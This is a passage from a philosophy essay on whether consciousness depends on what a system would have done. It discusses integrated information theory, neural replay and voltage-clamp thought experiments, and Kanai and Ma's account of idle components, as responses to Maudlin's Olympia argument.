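The results for rule 90, the rule that the pupils with hats followed, show why the analysis covers groups as well as single cells. Each cell's next state depends on whether its two neighbours differ, so the state of one cell by itself doesn't help predict what any cell will do next. Two cells with one cell between them determine the middle cell's next state, so here too a group has an effect that none of its members has alone.

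Albantakis and Tononi also compare runs in which something does happen. Starting from a single live cell, rules 2, 74 and 106 all move it one place to the left at every step. The rules differ only for neighbourhoods with two live cells, which never arise on this run. Wolfram's classification, which depends on how the rules behave from other starting patterns, nevertheless places rule 106 among the complex rules and the other two among those that settle into stable or repeating patterns. Albantakis and Tononi describe this as a difference between what is "happening" in a system and what the system "is".

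They also compared Φ with how long a ring can run before it settles down or starts to repeat. Φ values for six-cell rings correlated with the longest such runs on fourteen-cell rings (a rank correlation of 0.59), and values for five-cell rings correlated with the longest runs on fifteen-cell rings (0.53). In these systems, a fairly high Φ seems to be necessary for complicated behaviour, but not sufficient. Φ is therefore a useful measure of what a rule can do, but this is not evidence that a dark ring has experiences. That claim still depends on accepting the theory's starting points.

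### Aaronson's circuit and Tononi's grid

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in 2014 that some very simple machines have far too much Φ. His example was a circuit that only decodes Reed–Solomon codes, which correct errors in stored or transmitted data. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he says the theory apparently implies that such a circuit, built on a large enough scale, would be vastly more conscious than a human being.

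Tononi replied in fourteen pages entitled "Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider". He accepted the conclusion and added that even a plain square grid of XOR gates, which come on when their inputs differ, would be conscious without Aaronson's special wiring. Aaronson estimated that a grid of n gates has a Φ of about √n, so adding gates can raise Φ without limit. An XOR gate stays off if both its inputs are off, so a large grid could start with every gate off, never do anything, and still be highly conscious.

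The example of a blank wall is meant to make this more plausible. A person looking at a blank wall sees an expanse with many distinguishable places, although nothing on the wall changes. Tononi's supporters think this sense of space comes from the cause–effect structure of the brain areas involved, which are connected like a grid. If so, a grid of gates might have something like the experience of empty space.

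The example shows that an experience can be rich in structure even when little is happening in it. But the person looking at the wall is already conscious, and their brain is busy throughout. Extending the conclusion to a dark grid of gates requires the theory itself. Anyone who agrees with Maudlin that a piece of metal between two motionless gears couldn't end a toothache will probably find a conscious dark grid at least as hard to accept.

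### A computer that simulates four units

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) used the theory to argue that computationalism is false, although both views make experience depend on what a system would have done. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, they compared a small system with a computer that simulates it perfectly.

The small system consists of four connected logic gates called P, Q, R and S. The computer that simulates it has 117 units. Four registers hold the simulated states of the gates, and a program encodes the small system's transition probability matrix. A multiplexer combines the present state with the program to find the next state, and a clock determines when the registers change. The computer needs eight updates to simulate one step, but it reproduces the small system's sequence of states indefinitely.

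Marshall and colleagues report that the four gates form a single complex with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole has a φ of zero and breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. They also obtained the same kind of result for other states of the system, and grouping the computer's units into larger components did not reproduce the original structure. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) compares the computer as a whole to "dust", because on this theory it is not a single thing.

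They then replaced the small system with another four-unit system, which ran the cellular automaton rule 110. Its cause–effect structure was very different from the first system's, but when the computer simulated it, the computer's own structures remained as simple as before. What the theory attributes to the computer therefore depends very little on what its program simulates.

The computer supports the same counterfactuals as the four gates, because its program contains the right next state for all 16 combinations of P, Q, R and S. It also has a separate register for each of P, Q, R and S. It therefore seems to meet even Chalmers's requirements for implementing the small system, and a computationalist who follows him should say that any experience of the four gates would also occur in the computer. On integrated information theory, it also matters how the parts make the counterfactuals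 true. The gates act on one another directly, whereas the computer's registers influence one another only through shared components, and these bottlenecks break the system up.

Tononi and Koch hold that even a digital computer simulating a human brain neuron by neuron would experience nothing. If their theory is true, this makes functionalism about consciousness false, according to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015). But the theory doesn't require living tissue. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) allows that a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as a human one if its physical parts had a very similar causal structure.

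None of this is independent evidence against computationalism, because the result follows from integrated information theory's definition of φ. A computationalist could equally object that the theory distinguishes between two systems whose four units, simulated or real, respond identically in every case. But the example shows that rejecting computationalism is not enough to avoid the puzzle about unused parts. Muhlestein rejected computationalism partly because a projector that changed no reading could hardly remove an experience. Integrated information theory is also incompatible with computationalism, yet it implies that powering down a cell that was never going to light up can change what a system experiences.

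The theory would also have the odd consequence that if an ordinary computer with one processor ran Woody's program, there would be no Woody to smell the rose. The lit array has no central processor, and each of its cells acts directly on its neighbours, so it might well have a high Φ. But a blank array might too, as Tononi's dark grid does. Whatever the array experienced would depend on how its cells affect one another, and we have no particular reason to expect that experience to be the smell of a rose.

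## Replaying recorded activity into neurons, 2022 to 2025

One could also replay a recording into a living brain. In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) describe how this might work by extending techniques that neuroscientists already use on single cells. In 2025 they added a computer simulation in which the replaying device can have no effect on the neurons. The thought experiment mainly challenges the view that experience depends on the brain's activity, while the simulation mainly challenges the view that it depends on computation.

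### A brain replayed, disconnected and scattered

Neurons signal with action potentials, which are brief spikes of voltage. In the thought experiment, a woman looks at a screen and presses a button when she is conscious of a green light, while equipment records every spike in every neuron of her brain. Nobody can make such a recording yet, because the largest electrode array at the time had 65,536 channels and the brain has about 86 billion neurons. But replay works on a small scale. Researchers have recorded a spike on one side of a squid's giant synapse (a junction between two neurons), played it back into the same cell, and got practically the same response on the other side.

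Gidon and colleagues start from the hypothesis that the firing of neurons causes the woman's experience. They then change her brain in three steps and ask whether the hypothesis still seems credible.

First, they play the recording back into all the neurons. They use voltage clamps, devices that hold a neuron's voltage at a chosen value, to make each neuron repeat its recorded spikes regardless of signals from other neurons. If neuron A made neuron B fire during the recording, both now fire at the same moments as before, but the clamps cause both spikes. The clamps also drive the neurons that control the woman's hand, so she presses the button again.

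Next, they imagine blocking the synapses by shining a light on her brain. Light-sensitive receptors, added to her neurons beforehand, then stop the neurons from affecting one another. The spikes don't change, because the clamps were already determining when each neuron fired.

Finally, surgeons cut out her visual cortex, the area that processes what she sees, and keep it alive elsewhere while the clamps go on driving both parts. If she still sees green, further cuts shouldn't matter, and the experience should survive even when all her neurons are in different places. Someone who thinks the experience survives the cutting but not the removal has to explain why distance matters, and whether brains of different sizes differ in consciousness for the same reason.

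The neuroscientist Anna Schapiro put a similar series of cases to people on Twitter, in which the replay covers 30 seconds of waving at a mirror. *How much can we change the causality of the brain and keep consciousness?* (2022), a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, reports that 70% thought the experience would return during the replay, but only 28% thought so if the experimenters also blocked the synapses. Sending the neurons to laboratories around the world lowered the figure to 24%, and playing the spikes in the wrong order lowered it to 11%. The biggest drop came from blocking the synapses, which doesn't affect when any neuron fires. Some respondents may have pictured a replay that only prompts the neurons while they go on influencing one another.

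A computationalist can reject the hypothesis at the first step because the neurons no longer make one another fire, which is the reason Maudlin gave about Zuboff's cartridges. Gidon and colleagues suspect that this causal requirement may be an ad hoc way to avoid concluding that scattered brains are conscious. But computationalists did not invent the requirement for this case, since Chalmers had used it against Putnam's rock in the 1990s. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely. Gidon and colleagues think this theory gives no reason to deny that the replay produces consciousness, because the clamps reproduce the whole pattern of broadcasting. But broadcasting information means making it available to other parts of the brain, and during the replay no part can use what another sends.

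The experiment poses a greater problem for the view that experience supervenes on activity. If the relevant activity is only the firing of neurons, this view implies that the scattered brain sees green. One could reply that a signal crossing a synapse is also activity, and that the second step stops it. Gidon and colleagues say they could also record and replay other processes, such as the release of chemical transmitters. But they couldn't replay a signal passing between neurons that have no contact. Someone who counts that passage as activity can hold that experience depends on activity and still deny that the scattered neurons have any experience. Theories that identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field also avoid the conclusion, because moving the neurons apart changes the field.

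*How much can we change the causality of the brain and keep consciousness?* raises the objection that a replay may not be an experience at all if the person cannot remember it afterwards. The brain is thought to store memories by changing the strength of its synapses, so someone whose synapses were blocked would remember nothing of the replay. But people forget experiences they have had, so the objection shows at most that nobody could check whether the person had an experience during the replay.

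Gidon and colleagues compare the brain with other organs. If someone replayed the recorded activity of every muscle cell in a heart, the heart would pump blood even though its cells no longer affected one another, and a replayed stomach would digest food. They ask why a replayed brain should not produce consciousness. A computationalist would answer that pumping depends on what the muscle does to the blood, whereas consciousness depends on how the parts of the brain affect one another. The comparison therefore supports consciousness in the replayed brain only if we assume that consciousness is like pumping in this respect. *The Neural Replay Thought Experiment*, a later preprint, asks about intelligence as well as consciousness. A computationalist might prefer the comparison with intelligence, because a replayed brain couldn't solve a problem that wasn't in the recording.

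They also see a practical consequence for artificial vision. Electrodes in the visual cortex already let some blind patients see. If experience requires neurons to affect one another, adding electrodes should at some point start to make a patient's vision worse. This would be hard to detect by asking the patient, because if the controlled neurons fired just as they would have naturally, the rest of the brain would receive the same signals and the patient would give the same report.

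### Five neurons and a voltage clamp

Gidon and colleagues built the 2025 simulation in NEURON, a program for modelling nerve cells. Their artificial subject has a light sensor for eyes, two input nodes, and a visual cortex of five identical neurons, called a to e. The input nodes represent the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eyes to the cortex. One node excites neuron a and the other neuron b. The cortical neurons form a ring in which each receives signals from the preceding three, so neuron d receives them from a, b and c. No neuron fires without input. Each spike halves the strength of the synapses it passes through, which stops the ring from exciting itself indefinitely. The synapses then recover with a time constant of one second.

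Green light turns on both input nodes, and all five cortical neurons fire. Red light turns on only the node connected to b, and blue light only the one connected to a. One active node can make the neuron it connects to fire, but not the other four. The network therefore distinguishes green from other colours, which Gidon and colleagues call "hue-computation". They use the network to stand in for whatever computation the reader considers sufficient for an experience, and don't claim that five neurons could be conscious of green.

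They recorded the voltage of every cortical neuron under green light and considered two ways of playing it back. A feedforward replay sets each neuron's voltage to the recorded value and ignores its inputs, as the clamps did in the 2022 experiment. A feedback replay leaves the neurons connected. At every moment, the clamp compares each neuron's measured voltage with the recorded value and injects enough current to remove any difference, or none if the two match.

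In the dark, the feedback replay injected the current that the input nodes would have supplied under green light, so all five neurons fired just as they had then. Under red light, neuron b received its normal input, so the clamp supplied only the input that neuron a was missing. Under green light, the clamp injected no current.

```
 light    clamp    clamp's current    clamp's current    neurons
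                   into a             into b             that fire
 green    off      none               none               all five
 red      off      none               none               only b
 none     on       missing input      missing input      all five
 red      on       missing input      none               all five
 green    on       none               none               all five
```

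Neurons c, d and e receive signals only from within the cortex. Once a and b fire on schedule, these three get all the input they need, so the clamp adds nothing to them, even in the dark.

### Two ways of doing nothing

Under green light, the network does the same thing whether the clamp is on or off. Gidon and colleagues say the clamp does nothing in either case, but they distinguish "Nothing type I", in which it is switched off, from "Nothing type II", in which it is switched on but has nothing to correct. The two cases would have differed under red light, which would have made only b fire with the clamp off. With the clamp on, all five neurons would have fired under any light. Gidon and colleagues coined the term "counterfactual eraser" and use the clamp as their example.

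Suppose the experience of green depends on the hue-computation, and the computation depends on how the network would respond to other colours. Switching on the clamp replaces the computation with a fixed sequence, so it should change or end the experience. But no neuron's voltage changes, and the neurons still fire because of the signals they send one another. Gidon and colleagues find it paradoxical that a device could change someone's consciousness while doing nothing to their brain.

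This case reverses Maudlin's Olympia, in which idle parts supplied the counterfactuals that the working part lacked. The working part here does compute, but the idle device removes its counterfactuals.

They contrast the clamp with a pair of glasses that turn all light green. The glasses would also make all five neurons fire whatever the subject looked at, but the cortex could still respond to other signals, as the program of Bishop's robot could after its camera link broke. A computationalist can therefore say that the clamp affects the experience of green but the glasses don't.

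In the simulation, this distinction is very fine. In the dark, the clamp gives neurons a and b exactly the current that the input nodes give them under green light, and gives the other neurons nothing, so it acts as an artificial eye. It differs from a device that merely sends the cortex a green signal only because it would also make other corrections if they were needed, and none are.

### Compared with projected light

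The simulation shows that the clamp stays idle, but it doesn't measure consciousness, so its results can't show whether an experience changed. The idleness was predictable, because a deterministic model produces the same voltages each time it receives the same input. The input nodes send their spikes at random intervals, but the intervals have to be the same on both runs, like the numbers in Woody's stored table. With fresh random intervals, the clamp would have had to inject current even under green light.

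The clamp is still a better way to remove counterfactual dependence than Muhlestein's projector. It adds nothing when the run matches the recording, so the objection about overdetermination does not apply to it.

The clamp can also correct errors in both directions, whereas the projector can only add signals and the selective light on the shutters can only remove them. If every cell of the blinker's three-by-three grid had a clamp, the clamps would switch on a missing right-hand cell in the row or switch off an extra live cell above the middle, and the recorded column would follow in both cases. Under Conway's rule, only the complete row, out of 512 possible starting patterns, leads to this column. The clamped grid's first step would therefore follow Conway's rule from just one starting pattern, compared with at least 64 for the projected array.

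The clamp resembles the backup assassin who holds fire after seeing the other one shoot, except that the clamp stays ready to intervene throughout. If a signal failed at the last moment, the clamp would replace it. No spike therefore depends on the signals that produced it, so Lewis's chains of dependence can't show that those signals caused it. If causation is the same as dependence, the neurons no longer make one another fire, even though nothing has interfered with them. Gidon and colleagues instead use a mechanistic notion of causation, close to Hall's idea of production, under which the clamp leaves all the causes in place.

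A computationalist who relies on production therefore avoids the paradox, because the subject sees green whether the clamp is on or off. Gidon and colleagues object that a sequence without counterfactuals is so trivial that even a rock would implement it, but requiring production excludes the rock.

They also draw the practical conclusion that people are more likely to mistake unconscious machines for conscious ones than to overlook consciousness in machines that have it. This conclusion depends on giving up computationalism altogether, but the paradox is a problem only for computationalists who require the counterfactuals to hold.

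In a living brain, the clamp could not stay idle, because neurons are noisy and a second run would never exactly match the first. Gidon and colleagues admit that nobody could replay the noise in individual chemical reactions. They say the clamp could instead cancel the new noise's effects on each neuron's voltage and restore the recorded effects, but it would have to inject current to do so. Nothing type II therefore requires a deterministic system. A deterministic system is enough for an argument against computationalism, which allows a deterministic simulation to be conscious. But their claim that the conclusions carry over to real neurons faces a problem, because the clamp would be constantly acting on the brain. Gidon and colleagues leave aside theories on which consciousness requires true randomness.

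### Whether the clamp is part of the machine

A computationalist might object that an electrode controller is outside the brain and so is not part of its computation. Gidon and colleagues reply by describing the two replays in a Turing machine. They imagine giving the machine a tape that encodes the green light and recording everything the machine does with it.

A feedforward replay bypasses the machine's table and makes the head repeat its recorded writing and movements without reading the tape, much as Olympia's arm does. A feedback replay lets the head follow the table and intervenes only when the result differs from the recording. With the green tape, it monitors the head without intervening. With a red tape, it would override the table, so the machine could never reach some of the states it otherwise would have reached. Gidon and colleagues conclude that the replay has become part of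 the machine's rules, even though the table is unchanged. How much the replay changes the machine depends on what proportion of the machine's states the green run uses.

Mallah had described a similar monitor in 2014 and treated it as lying outside the computer. The red tape shows that the machine and the monitor together respond differently from the machine alone, but that doesn't settle whether the monitor is part of the computer. Tying someone's hands also changes how they would respond to a thrown ball, and nobody thinks the rope is part of their mind. The clamp interferes much more directly than a rope does, since it could control every neuron. Even so, Gidon and colleagues need a reason to think that the experience belongs to the network and the clamp together, and not to the network alone, which would respond normally if someone unplugged the clamp.

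*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* has a rule about idle parts that might decide this. A component counts only if it helps produce the system's current state, as a register does if the system reads and writes it at every step, so an idle clamp would not count. But the paper also requires the system to respond correctly when someone intervenes on its parts. Whether the clamped network passed would depend on whether the clamp was on during the interventions, and it is not obvious which condition the rule requires.

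The clamp measures voltages and compares them with the recording throughout the run, unlike the piece of metal between Olympia's gears, which did nothing. If the clamp counts as part of the system, switching it on changes the system's activity. Someone who accepts that experience supervenes on activity could then allow that the experience might change too, though it would be odd if it changed because of measurements that had no effect on the brain.

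Gidon and colleagues compare their eraser with philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1969 example about moral responsibility. In it, Jones plans to do something immoral, and someone has secretly put a device in his brain that will make him do it if he changes his mind. He goes ahead on his own, so the device never acts. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is responsible for what he did, although he could not have avoided it.

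Frankfurt's device can bring about its result by any means, whereas the clamp prescribes what every neuron does from moment to moment. Gidon and colleagues therefore imagine replacing the device in Jones's brain with a clamp. If Jones acts exactly as the recording prescribes, the clamp does nothing, and Frankfurt would still hold him responsible. But a computationalist who thinks consciousness requires the counterfactuals may have to say that Jones acted voluntarily with diminished consciousness or none. Gidon and colleagues ask whether that computationalist could still blame him.

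The example is awkward for computationalists, but it doesn't show that experience is independent of counterfactuals. People who agree with Frankfurt think responsibility depends on why Jones acted, but experience might depend on something else.

Anaesthesia fits the view that only activity matters to consciousness, but doesn't establish it. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Colin Klein has pointed out that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking mechanisms that would otherwise have been active, not ones that would have stayed idle. But a drug that spreads through the brain presumably blocks both, so the loss of consciousness doesn't show whether blocking the idle ones alone would have had any effect.

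### Natural counterfactuals

Integrated information theory implies that the woman in the 2022 experiment loses consciousness at the first step, because the clamps override all interaction between her neurons. Gidon and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the feedback replay. They argue that the clamp isn't one of the network's own units, because it reacts much faster than a neuron and responds to tiny changes in voltage as well as to spikes. It is an outside constraint that leaves the network only one possible course, which greatly reduces Φ. On this theory too, then, a clamp that does nothing to the brain can diminish an experience.

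Gidon and colleagues say that this doesn't formally challenge the theory, because it is about what a system is, whereas functionalism is about what a system does. This distinction seems unfair to functionalists, because the same paper defines a computation partly by the transitions a system would make on other inputs. A computationalist can therefore equally say that the clamp changes what the network is.

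Gidon and colleagues suggest that experience may depend on "natural counterfactuals" instead of computational ones. A brain and a microprocessor might carry out the same computation under normal conditions, but they would react very differently to changes in temperature, pressure or acidity because they are made of different materials. They say that erasing the brain's natural counterfactuals would require altering its physical structure or dynamics. An idle clamp alters neither, so on this view it should leave the experience unchanged.

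But the clamp seems to affect both kinds of counterfactual in the same way. If the brain warmed up while the clamp was on, the clamp would hold each neuron to its recorded voltage and cancel the electrical effects of the heat, just as it would cancel the effects of a red light. One could say that the tissue would still be disposed to react to heat because it is physically unchanged, but in that sense it would also still be disposed to react to red light. Whether the clamp erases anything again depends on whether the clamp counts as part of the system. The suggestion also doesn't specify which natural counterfactuals matter. For example, a brain would cook at 100 °C, but it is hard to see how that could contribute to seeing green.

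Aru later developed a related view with Borjan Milinkovic, called biological computationalism. According to Neuroscience News' *Consciousness May Require a New Kind of Computation*, a mind-like machine may need a kind of computing that doesn't divide neatly into software and hardware. Its processes would interact across many levels and depend on real time and energy. This view would explain why the material matters, and the important features would lie in what the brain is actually doing. A clamp that injected no current would leave those features unchanged.

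## Locating the counterfactuals in present structure, 2006 to 2026

A glass vase is fragile even while it stands untouched on a shelf. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions*, the vase apparently owes its fragility to its irregular atomic structure, which it has all along, whereas it would seem mysterious for objects to differ only in what they might do. A computationalist can say the same of a brain or a grid of cells. What it would have done on other inputs depends on its construction, which it has during the actual run. Chrisley argued along these lines about Bishop's robots in 2006.

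This doesn't yet answer Maudlin, because the piece of metal between Olympia's gears was also present throughout. A computationalist still has to say which parts of the present structure belong to the computation, and justify that choice on grounds other than the convenient result it gives for Olympia.

### Computing on some inputs but not others

In *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, Klein (2008) reduces the difficulty to two claims, that experience depends on activity and that computation depends on structure. Together they seem to imply that experience can't depend on computation. The superfluous structure consists of parts like the copies of Klara, which make the machine satisfy its machine table but are inactive during the run.

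Klein keeps the claim about experience and revises the one about computation. He adopts a dispositional theory of implementation, which says that computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that implements the program. In the turnstile, for example, a customer's coin trips a ratchet that was disposed to release the bolt, and the release is a step in the computation. Holding firm against a push would have been another step, but nobody pushed on the day when everybody paid, so the turnstile with the cracked bolt went through the same steps that day as a sound one would have. Klein concludes that a system can implement a program running on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them.

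If someone erases the unused instructions from Bishop's robot, it no longer meets Chalmers's definition. But on Klein's account it still implements the program running on red, so a computationalist can say that it still sees red.

It also follows that connecting or disconnecting the copies of Klara makes no difference to whether Olympia has a toothache. That depends on what the arm does. In *Olympia and Other O-Machines*, Klein identifies the basic operations of a computer with the places where someone could intervene in it. Klara has such a place between reading a trough and turning the next gear. The arm has none, because it doesn't read the troughs and only makes the next change on its list. As Standish summarises the objection, Olympia's answers are the output of a computation that somebody has already carried out, so its own computing isn't the kind that experience might depend on. If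 that is right, Klein avoids Maudlin's contradiction as Barnes does, by denying that Olympia has a toothache, whether or not the copies are connected.

Computationalists still have to say what determines which program a system is running. In Standish's example of "or" and "and", the two instructions give the same result when both registers hold the same value. A circuit for "or" and a circuit for "and" have different dispositions, but such a run doesn't use the dispositions that distinguish them. If these dispositions determine which program is running, and the experience depends on the program, then the experience again depends on unused abilities. To avoid this, a computationalist should say that the experience depends only on what the two runs have in common. Many different programs would then be sufficient for the same experience, such as a toothache, which is a small concession.

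### What Maudlin's argument assumes

Klein returned to Maudlin in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* (2018). He uses the phrase "exploding implementation" for arguments like Putnam's about the rock, and points out that Maudlin's argument doesn't require implementation to explode. Maudlin assumes that suitable requirements about counterfactuals would prevent this.

Maudlin's argument depends on those requirements. Without them, Olympia's bare arm would count as running the toothache program, since it makes the right changes in the right order, and connecting or disconnecting the copies of Klara would make no difference. A computationalist would then have to accept that the arm had a toothache, which is unattractive but not contradictory.

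So improving the answer to Putnam does not help against Maudlin, because each conditional that Chalmers added to the requirement is another that an idle part could make true. Klein's 2008 proposal is more promising because it reduces what a single episode of computing requires.

Klein also notes that Maudlin interprets computationalism narrowly, as the claim that some Turing machine can be conscious. But the nine lamps with a timer and a spare computer show that the trick behind Olympia also works for a grid of cells, so Olympia also concerns people who think consciousness needs a different kind of computer, perhaps one with many parts working at once.

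### One objection among fourteen

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andres Campero and colleagues, sorts fourteen objections to consciousness in digital computers by level, according to whether they concern a system's inputs and outputs, its algorithm or its physical organisation. It also grades the objections by what they would establish if they succeeded. The lowest grade is for objections to computational functionalism that leave open whether digital computers can be conscious. The middle grade is for practical obstacles, and the highest is for arguments that digital consciousness is impossible.

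Campero and colleagues place the counterfactual problem at the physical level and give it the lowest grade. They place integrated information theory at the same level but give it the highest grade. The low grade for the counterfactual problem seems right, because a working computer has plenty of physical activity. If experience depends on activity, a computer might have the right kind, though not because of the program it runs. Jaan Aru, one of the paper's four authors, also worked on the voltage-clamp simulation, which led to a more sceptical conclusion about conscious machines. The counterfactual problem alone doesn't support that conclusion.

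Campero and colleagues are willing to suppose that requiring the right counterfactuals answers Putnam's argument about the rock, and that a videotape of someone's life therefore computes nothing. They think a version of the problem survives, because this requirement makes computation depend on what would have happened, while experience seems to depend only on what does happen.

Their illustration is less convincing. They say that two things can differ in what they compute without differing in what they do, and they use the example of the circuit that computes "and" or "or" depending on which voltage stands for true. But the circuit would respond to every pair of voltages the same way under either reading, so the example concerns interpretation rather than counterfactuals. Standish's two programs are a better example, because they would have behaved differently with other values.

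Campero and colleagues cite Tomer Fekete and Shimon Edelman, who demand that anyone who thinks experience depends on potential activity explain how. In a footnote, Campero and colleagues suggest an explanation may be possible. A zero in the list of numbers that represents something inside a machine-learning model carries information, and so does an artificial neuron that isn't firing.

That is true, but the model normally uses the zero. On every run, the next stage multiplies it by a weight and adds the result to a total. The zero is like a dark cell that its neighbours' updates depend on at every step, whereas a copy of Klara sits idle beside its trough and nothing uses it. Computationalists could base a defence of their view on this difference.

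### A register, a circuit, a table and a recording

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, by Ryota Kanai and Shuqin Ma, contains such a defence. It revises a theory they published earlier in 2026, which defines a system's state as the outputs it would give to every possible series of inputs. That theory can't distinguish a working machine from a huge table of answers. In the new version, Kanai and Ma also ask how the system would respond if someone intervened on its internal parts, and what reading those parts would reveal.

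They define a state's role as a function that takes an intervention, a series of further inputs, and a set of parts to read, and gives the sequence of readings that would follow. Two states of a system are equivalent only if their roles agree for every combination that the system's own organisation allows.

Their example has two internal variables, x and y, and an input u. Each is 0 or 1, and x is also the output. At each step, x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of the old x and u was 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose both variables start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0, 0. The columns on the right show what happens if someone sets y to 0 at step 1.

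```
                  undisturbed          y set to 0 at step 1
 step             0  1  2  3  4        0  1  2  3  4
 input u          1  0  0  0           1  0  0  0
 y                0  1  0  1  0        0  0  0  0  0
 x (output)       0  0  1  0  1        0  0  0  0  0
```

Kanai and Ma compare four devices that could produce the undisturbed output. One has the same organisation as the example, with separate registers for x and y that it reads and rewrites at every step. Setting its y register to 0 at step 1 produces the result on the right.

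An unfolded circuit has a separate part for each variable at each step, which makes ten parts for this run. Signals pass through it once, setting each part a single time. It gives the same output as the registers for any inputs, as long as the run has no more steps than the circuit. But no single part represents y throughout the run. An experimenter could keep y at 0 by holding one register, but in the circuit they would have to hold every part for y. Kanai and Ma therefore count the two organisations as different, though they leave open whether the difference matters to consciousness.

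A lookup table stores the right output for every possible history of inputs. If the inputs are binary, there are 16 histories of four inputs and more than a million of twenty. But setting the variable x to 1 doesn't correspond to anything in the table unless some part of the table already works as x does.

A recording stores only the outputs 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. It would give the same outputs whatever the inputs were, so it does not reproduce even the relationship between input and output.

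### Components at work on the actual run

One could still match the states of a rock to this example by choosing suitable labels. To prevent this, Kanai and Ma require an intrinsic partition, a way of grouping a system's physical states that reflects distinctions in the system itself. Each group counts as one computational state. They set five conditions:

1. Physical processes inside the system bring about the changes from one group to the next.
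2. Interventions alter those changes, and the readings of the parts, in a lawful way.
3. Renaming the variables leaves the structure the same.
4. What distinguishes one group from another is its causal role, not a meaning that an observer gives it.
5. The present group, the intervention and the input together determine the next group.

The Game of Life shows what the fifth condition excludes. Suppose we group the patterns of a three-by-three grid by their number of live cells. A row of three live cells leads to another pattern with three, but three live cells in the corners lead to a single live cell in the middle. The number of live cells at one step doesn't determine the number at the next, so this grouping isn't an intrinsic partition.

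Kanai and Ma then define when one system realises the organisation of another. Roughly, the states, inputs, interventions and readings of the two systems must match, and so must everything that would follow from them. They prove that if an experience depends only on this organisation, any system that realises the organisation has the experience. As they acknowledge, the proof follows almost immediately from the definitions, so the argument depends mainly on whether the definitions are right.

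They answer Maudlin by restricting which counterfactuals belong to the organisation. A counterfactual counts only if the component that carries it is "load-bearing", meaning the component helps produce the system's present state on the actual run. The y register qualifies because the device reads and rewrites it at every step. It is also the part an experimenter would change to find out what would have happened otherwise. The stopped copies of Klara don't qualify, because the run would be exactly the same without them.

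Kanai and Ma intend this one condition to exclude both a recording, which has too few counterfactuals, and Olympia, whose counterfactuals are in idle parts. (They name Olympia's armature as the idle component. In Maudlin's machine the armature is active and the copies are idle, but the argument makes sense if it is about the copies.) Barnes had also required the input to be an active cause of the computing. Kanai and Ma require the same parts to have both the activity and the counterfactuals.

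It isn't clear that the restriction to working components follows from the five conditions, as they claim. They argue that an idle component fails the conditions about interventions and renaming. But if someone changes the water in a trough, the float moves, the chain pulls out the block, and a copy of Klara lawfully takes over. Renaming an idle copy's variables doesn't change it either. The restriction looks like a sixth condition, which may be reasonable but needs its own defence.

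### Which parts are at work?

The restriction seems to suit Muhlestein's free-running array very well. Every cell updates at every time step, so all of them are active, and they carry all the counterfactuals without backup machinery. If Kanai and Ma are right about what matters, Woody's counterfactual sensitivity belongs to his organisation, and he can smell the rose without depending on anything idle.

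But Kanai and Ma describe a working component in two ways that don't always agree. They say the device reads and writes the y register at every step, which suggests that a component is working if the system uses it. They also say removing Olympia's idle component would leave the present activity unchanged, which suggests that a component is working only if removing it would change something.

The four corner cells of the blinker's three-by-three grid pass the test of use, because they update at every tick and their neighbours' detectors check them each time. But they fail the test of removal, because cutting their power leaves the other five cells behaving exactly as before. The grid keeps all 512 of its conditionals if the corners count, but only 23 if they don't.

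The same thing can happen in Kanai and Ma's own example. Suppose both variables start at 0 and every input is 0. The y register then contains 0 at every step, and replacing it with a wire that always signalled 0 wouldn't change the output. By the test of removal, the register is idle on this run, so the device wouldn't realise the organisation it was supposed to illustrate. Kanai and Ma therefore seem to need the test of use.

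That test applies to the small Olympia made from nine lamps, whose spare computer is idle because the sensors start it only when something goes wrong. A builder could instead leave the computer running, so that it works out the next pattern by Conway's rule at every step, and add a switch that uses the computer's answer only if it differs from the timer's. The computer would then be in use throughout. A computationalist need not object, because something in the device would now really be applying the rule.

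A harder problem concerns the inside of a working component. Suppose each cell of the grid looks up its next state in a small memory with 18 entries, one for each combination of its own state and the number of live neighbours. The nine memories have 162 entries in all. While the blinker runs, the middle cell and the four corners use one entry each, and the other four cells use two each. The cells therefore use 13 entries and never read the other 149.

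Suppose someone erases those 149. If a component is a whole cell, the working components have lost nearly all their counterfactuals, and the grid no longer realises its organisation. If a component is a single entry, the grid has lost only idle parts, which never counted towards its organisation. This is the problem of Bishop's erased instructions on a smaller scale.

Kanai and Ma acknowledge that their conditions allow several intrinsic partitions of the same system, at different scales, and that they have no rule for choosing one. Integrated information theory uses only the scale at which its measure of integration is highest, but Kanai and Ma allow that a system might have experiences at more than one scale. This is part of their reply to the example of a computer that simulates four logic gates. They object that the analysis used the computer's hardware elements as its units, when the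 computer's own organisation might involve combinations of those elements.

They also say that the problem of scale doesn't affect their main results, because those results apply to whichever scale is right. This is a fair defense of the proof, but their answer to Maudlin relies on the claim that certain parts are idle, and whether a part is idle can depend on the scale.

### Idle parts that remove counterfactuals

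Kanai and Ma apply the restriction to Olympia, whose idle parts supply counterfactuals. They don't discuss idle parts that remove counterfactuals, such as the clamp, but the restriction is worth trying on these too.

Under green light, the clamp injects no current. If idle parts don't count as part of the system, the system consists only of the five neurons and their connections. Switching on the clamp then leaves the system unchanged, so the network still computes the hue and the subject still sees green. This would be a satisfying answer to the paradox Gidon and colleagues described.

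But the counterfactuals describe what would happen if someone intervened, and almost any intervention would reveal the clamp. If an experimenter silenced neuron a, the clamp would inject current until the neuron fired on schedule. The neurons are active, so they are the right kind of component to support counterfactuals, but the counterfactuals they are supposed to support are false while the clamp is on. Kanai and Ma's restriction specifies which parts can contribute a counterfactual to the organisation, but not which parts can remove one.

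A natural remedy is to treat both kinds of part alike and remove everything idle before making any interventions.

```
 device                       what remains          on other inputs
 Olympia                      the arm               repeats the same run
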